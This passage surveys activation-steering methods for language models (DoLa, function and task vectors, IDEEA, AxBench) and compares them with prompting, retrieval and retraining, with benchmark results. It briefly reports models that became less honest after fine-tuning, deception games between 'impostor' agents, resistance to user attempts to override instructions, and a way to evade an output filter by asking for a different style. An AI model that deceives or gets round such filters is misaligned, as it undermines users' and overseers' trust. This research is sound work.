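Many steering methods became established after tests on only a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The creators of DoLa, the layer-comparison method, had reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on 10 models, using TruthfulQA questions that have one correct option. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in Llama-7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. It stayed the same in five models and fell in three, including a drop from 44% to 39% in Qwen2-72B. These figures use the settings that scored best for each model on the test itself, which favours DoLa, yet it still failed to improve accuracy in eight of the 10 models.

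DoLa assumes that the right answer gains probability gradually over the layers, which would make comparing with an early layer informative. But in many of the models, the right and wrong answers both stayed improbable until the same late layer and then rose together. Part of the original gain also came from a scoring error. On a version of the test with several correct options, DoLa raised Llama-7B's published score from 41% to 64%, but only to 52% when scored with proper probabilities.

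The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, do change hidden states. Each turns a few examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector that should make the model perform the task without seeing the examples. Da Silva and colleagues compared the model's accuracy using the vector with its accuracy when given five examples in the prompt. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Task vectors did so in 35% when the best layer was chosen for each combination.

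For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues also tried eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads at every layer and kept the best result. This raised the 20% to 52%, but almost a quarter of the combinations still didn't reach half of the five-example accuracy. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the tested models that had at least 13 billion parameters. They found no architectural feature that explained the differences.

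Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the results for their two models, and concluded that how well a vector works depends mostly on the dataset. They tested only two models and one method, so they could not have seen the kind of variation that Da Silva and colleagues found.

Hallucination vectors also vary between models. The table gives Ding and colleagues' control scores for ordinary prompts.

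| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| First principal component | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The principal component had a strong effect in the wrong direction in the smaller Llama model and almost no effect in the others. One possible reason is that this method doesn't determine the sign of the direction by itself. Inference-Time Intervention gained 0.24 in one model and 0.05 in another. The accuracy figures in the same experiment are consistent with a test of 50 questions, so chance could explain the small differences but probably not the large ones.

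A vector can still work after the model it came from is trained further. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation*, an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B worked on a copy that had become less honest after training on risky financial data. It raised the copy's honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 46% to 75–79%, well above the original model's 56%. Honesty steering also raised MASK scores in the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

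### More varied examples

An obvious remedy for overfitting to one topic is to build the direction from several. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained detectors of correct answers on three datasets and tested them on a held-out fourth. Compared with training on a single dataset, this raised detection scores on two sets of questions by 31 and 28 percentage points in Qwen2-7B, 42 and 33 in Mistral-7B, and 24 and 23 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In the much older GPT-2 models, the gain was at most about 5 points.

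*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reached the opposite conclusion. Across seven datasets, training on a mixture of tasks did not fix the failure to transfer, and no weighted sum of the other tasks' directions could recover the best direction for a new task. The two studies used different tasks, and a mixture may help only when it includes a task similar to the new one. Ying and colleagues' probe for all kinds of truth fits this, because its training data included every kind it did well on.

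These tests all measure detection, and Ying and colleagues' general direction didn't help when used for steering. So there is good evidence for using more varied contrast sets to build a gate, but much less evidence that they produce a better edit.

Varied examples may not always be necessary. The honesty vector in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* came from only 50 scenarios in which a model had to admit a mistake, yet it worked in different settings. In a game where two "impostors" must deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 80% or 95%, depending on the method. However, the impostors could also have lost more often because steering made them worse at the game, and the method that reached 95% was the one that reduced Llama's general abilities under honesty steering.

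### Edits that depend on the input

If examples need different pushes, the edit can adapt to each one. The two adaptive edits in that study act only on tokens whose reading r falls below a boundary m. One moves the reading to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the boundary:

new reading = r + 2α(m − r)

With m = 2 and α = 1, a reading of 0.5 becomes 3.5, one of 1.9 becomes 2.1, and one of 3 stays the same, so tokens far from honest get a large correction and borderline ones a small one. Both edits worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than the fixed vector, whose effect dropped sharply when the layer or strength changed slightly. The result therefore depends less on a lucky choice of settings.

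*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the direction as well. For each chosen attention head, it groups the outputs for true answers into two to six clusters, and does the same for false answers. It then pairs each false cluster with a true one so that the resulting directions are as similar as possible. While the model runs, the method picks a direction based on the head's current output, for example by finding the nearest cluster.

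Suppose the false clusters are centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the true ones at (1, 2) and (3, 2). Pairing each false cluster with the nearer true one gives the directions (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.6. The other pairing gives (3, 2) and (−3, 2), with a cosine of −0.38. The method chooses the first pairing because its cosine is higher. A single difference of means would give the direction (0, 2), which would move an output at (0, 0) to (0, 2), to the left of both true clusters.

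On TruthfulQA, this method raised the joint score for truth and informativeness by an average of 9.9% over the best fixed-direction method across six models from 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues built the directions from half of the questions and used the other half only for the final evaluation. This separation matters because they searched 45 combinations of heads, strengths and cluster numbers, compared with nine for Inference-Time Intervention.

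Both halves come from the same benchmark, however, and share its style and its focus on popular misconceptions. The gain is good evidence that different questions benefit from different directions, but it doesn't show that the clusters would work on a new topic. The method applies one of the clusters' directions even to an input that resembles none of them, and adding clusters gives it more room to overfit its examples.

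## When is steering a better choice than prompting, retrieval or retraining?

Prompting changes the model's input, retrieval adds documents to that input, and retraining changes the weights. Steering changes how the model uses its existing input and weights, so it is a poor choice when the model lacks the information it needs. When the model has the information but uses it badly, steering could help, but so could prompting or retraining.

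### Supplying a missing fact

A retrieval system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so it can supply facts that the model never learned. In a November 2026 review of 116 works, Huang cites results on FreshQA, a test that includes questions with changing answers and questions with false premises. Search results raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47.0 percentage points when every claim in the answer had to be correct, and by 31.4 points when only the main answer counted. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may gain more or less, but no model can learn about events from its training data if they happened after that data ended.

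Adding search results helps less when the prompt already contains more evidence. Going from one result to five added 9.2 points, while going from ten to fifteen added 2.0.

Retrieval fails when the search returns an outdated or misleading passage and the model relies on it. Labelling the passages by origin helps only a little. In one system, labels distinguishing retrieved text from the model's own raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions but lowered it by 0.7 points on TriviaQA. Steering could in principle help a model use its passages better, but the edits that Goyal and Daumé tested made models much worse at ignoring irrelevant passages.

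A system can also retrieve evidence after the model has written a draft. RARR, a method in Huang's review, finds unsupported claims, searches for evidence and revises the claims to match it. On drafts answering questions from the Natural Questions dataset, it raised the share of supported content by 8.0 points and preserved the draft's original intent in 90.0% of cases. A trained editing model with the same evidence gained 12.9 points but preserved the intent in only 16.0%. Like ordinary retrieval, RARR needs no access to hidden states.

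### Comparing layers instead of editing them

DoLa reads a model's hidden states without changing them. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into next-token probabilities. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, did the same with earlier layers. In LLaMA-7B, predictions of names and dates kept changing in the last few layers, while predictions of easy words such as "was" settled by the middle. They concluded that the later layers may be adding factual knowledge, so their method favours tokens whose probability has grown:

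score = log(probability at the final layer / probability at an earlier layer)

For each new token, the method chooses the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. Its final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 45% and "Olympia" 40%, so the model would normally answer "Seattle". DoLa instead chooses the token whose probability has grown by the largest factor since an earlier layer. If that layer gave "Seattle" 40% and "Olympia" 10%, their probabilities have grown by factors of about 1.1 and 4, so DoLa correctly chooses "Olympia". A nonsense token that rose from 0.001% to 0.1% would have grown by a factor of 100, so DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability.

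The published scores imply this breakdown of DoLa's mixed TruthfulQA results in LLaMA-33B, where fewer answers were true but more were both true and informative:

| Answer | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True but uninformative | 30.8% | 7.3% |
| False | 37.5% | 43.6% |

The model answered "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions without DoLa and 8.2% with it. Answering more often increased the number of both useful and false answers. The share of informative answers that were true also rose, from 46% to 53%, so DoLa did more than make the model answer more often. If a useful answer earns one point, DoLa improves the total score as long as a false answer loses less than about 2.9 points.

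DoLa raised both measures in the three other LLaMA sizes. Its joint score for the 7B model was 40.8, slightly below the 43.5 for Inference-Time Intervention. However, DoLa needs labelled examples only to choose which group of layers to compare. It makes text generation 1–8% slower. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct misinformation the model learned in training. DoLa also transferred poorly to other models when Da Silva and colleagues retested it.

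### Inserting a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a different task. Each method had to make a model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary instructions. The study tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 72 training examples that contained each concept and 72 that didn't. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction from the concept's description.

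A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of zero makes the whole score zero. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

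The table gives average steering scores. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to hidden states) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
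| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest overall, mainly because of its large lead in the 9B model. The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts best but steered poorly. LoReFT, which Wu, Arora and colleagues class as fine-tuning, changes hidden states without changing the model's weights. The weak results therefore come from particular ways of building the edit. Editing hidden states can work much better when researchers train the edit for the task.

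This ranking applies only partly to hallucination, recitation and bias. A model trained to follow instructions can easily mention a bridge when asked, but it can't give an accurate answer if it doesn't know one. The concepts are also unusual because they come from sparse autoencoder features, which, as *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out, are often very specific. AxBench measures side effects only through fluency and instruction following, so it wouldn't reveal a loss of factual knowledge.

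### Suppressing a concept, and newer methods

Suppressing a concept is closer to reducing a fault than adding one is. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested both tasks in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, using a new way of training steering vectors. Each training example pairs an ordinary answer with one that contains the concept. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the model favour the answer with the concept, and removing its direction makes the model favour the ordinary answer. To test suppression, the researchers gave the model prompts that invited the concept and scored whether its answers left the concept out.

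| Model and layer | Insert: prompt | Insert: vector | Suppress: prompt | Suppress: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 1.397 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 1.396 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 1.447 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 1.431 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.297 | 1.035 |
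| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.258 | 1.031 |

The vector outperformed prompting only once, when inserting concepts at layer 10 of the smallest model, and never when suppressing them. But steering was generally more robust than prompting when users tried to override the model's instructions.

Steering with sparse autoencoder features has improved too. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output, which nearly tripled the method's score on AxBench. Tripling the original 0.140 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B would give 0.42, still far below prompting's 1.07. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. When the steering strength was chosen separately for each feature, several sets of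 features matched AxBench's low-rank adapter but not prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.867 for a trained "shift adapter" and 0.914 for a low-rank adapter on Gemma-2-2B. Both are higher than the original 0.70–0.73 for prompting on that model, although differences between the experiments could explain some of the gap.

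### When prompting or retraining falls short

Steering has worked better than prompting in some tests of truthfulness and social bias. Zou and colleagues' contrast vector raised TruthfulQA scores when an instruction to be truthful didn't, and Karvonen and Marks's edit kept hiring gaps between groups small when an instruction not to discriminate stopped working reliably. In both cases, the model had the relevant information, but an instruction wasn't enough to make it behave well.

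But example answers in the prompt beat Inference-Time Intervention, and prompting was at least as powerful as Anthropic's features at changing political answers.

Steering's main advantage over retraining is that it needs less data and compute. CASAL taught models to abstain as well as ordinary fine-tuning did, with far fewer examples, although it also changes the model's weights, as fine-tuning does. At preventing recitation of memorised text, gated steering beat unlearning methods on some kinds of text and did much worse on others.

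### Preventing recitation

Developers can also reduce recitation before or during training, and removing duplicates from the training data is a good place to start. Satvaty and colleagues cite a finding that models generate a sequence that appears 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. Researchers also trained a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on web text, with and without duplicates. When the models wrote without a prompt, removing duplicates cut recitation to about a tenth. But the models trained on the cleaned data still recited more when the prompt came from a passage that originally had duplicates. Removing duplicates also can't protect rare private details, because they may appear only once.

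The "goldfish loss" leaves some tokens out of the training objective, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage. Suppose training skips 12 tokens in a 50-token passage, and the model has a 70% chance of guessing each one. Even if it recites the rest perfectly, it will reproduce the whole passage only 0.7¹² ≈ 1.4% of the time. It could still produce a near copy, and if each duplicate of the passage skips different tokens, the model could eventually learn them all. Satvaty and colleagues add that training methods like this may interfere with how models learn long-range connections in text.

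Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. It can make a planted secret indistinguishable from the alternatives, but it slows training and makes the model less useful.

An output filter can be added to a finished model. MemFree, for example, blocks any token that would complete a sequence from the training data. This greatly reduces copying, but a user can get around it by asking for a different style. A filter that looks for exact matches may miss a passage written in capital letters.

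| Method | When it acts | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Before training | The training data | Some recitation remains |
| Goldfish loss | During training | Control of training | Near copies |
| Output filter | While the model runs | A searchable copy of the text | Changes of style |
| Gated steering | While the model runs | Hidden states and examples of recitation | Edits to ordinary text |

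A filter seems the safer choice when a company has a list of the passages it must not reproduce, because it leaves other text unchanged. Steering is more attractive when no such list is available while the model runs. Neither method removes the passages from the model's weights. Retrieval can also reduce recitation of training data, but the model may then leak private information from the retrieved documents.

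### Access and cost

Many users can't steer at all, because most leading commercial models give them only text. They can still use prompting and retrieval.

| Method | Access | Preparation | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text | Writing and testing a prompt | A longer input |
| Retrieval | Text | A search service or document collection | A search and a much longer input |
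| DoLa | Predictions from several layers | Choosing a group of layers | 1–8% more time |
| Steering | Hidden states | Examples and a search over settings | Very little for a fixed vector |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Examples and training | None once merged into the weights |

Of the 44 core methods in Huang's review, 32 use existing components directly and 12 need calibration, such as using example data to estimate a direction or choose settings. Six of the 16 methods that act on internal states need calibration. These counts understate the work involved in steering because they exclude methods that train a probe, such as Inference-Time Intervention.

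Searching for good settings can take far more compute than running the edit. At a single layer, AxBench tries 14 strengths on 10 instructions, which is 140 answers per concept and 70,000 for 500 concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues also ran 72 to 168 tuning experiments for each combination of method and training objective.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains each vector's strength and direction together, so there is no need to search for the strength separately. The learning rates and starting values still need tuning, but only once for each layer of a model. The method changes the model's representations of only a few prompt tokens, which affects the answer because later tokens draw on them through attention. On AxBench, it worked better than a vector applied to every token.

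Once a vector is ready, a company can switch it on for some requests and off for others without keeping a second copy of the model. Low-rank adapters can do this too, but Wu, Yu and colleagues note that swapping them between requests adds computation.
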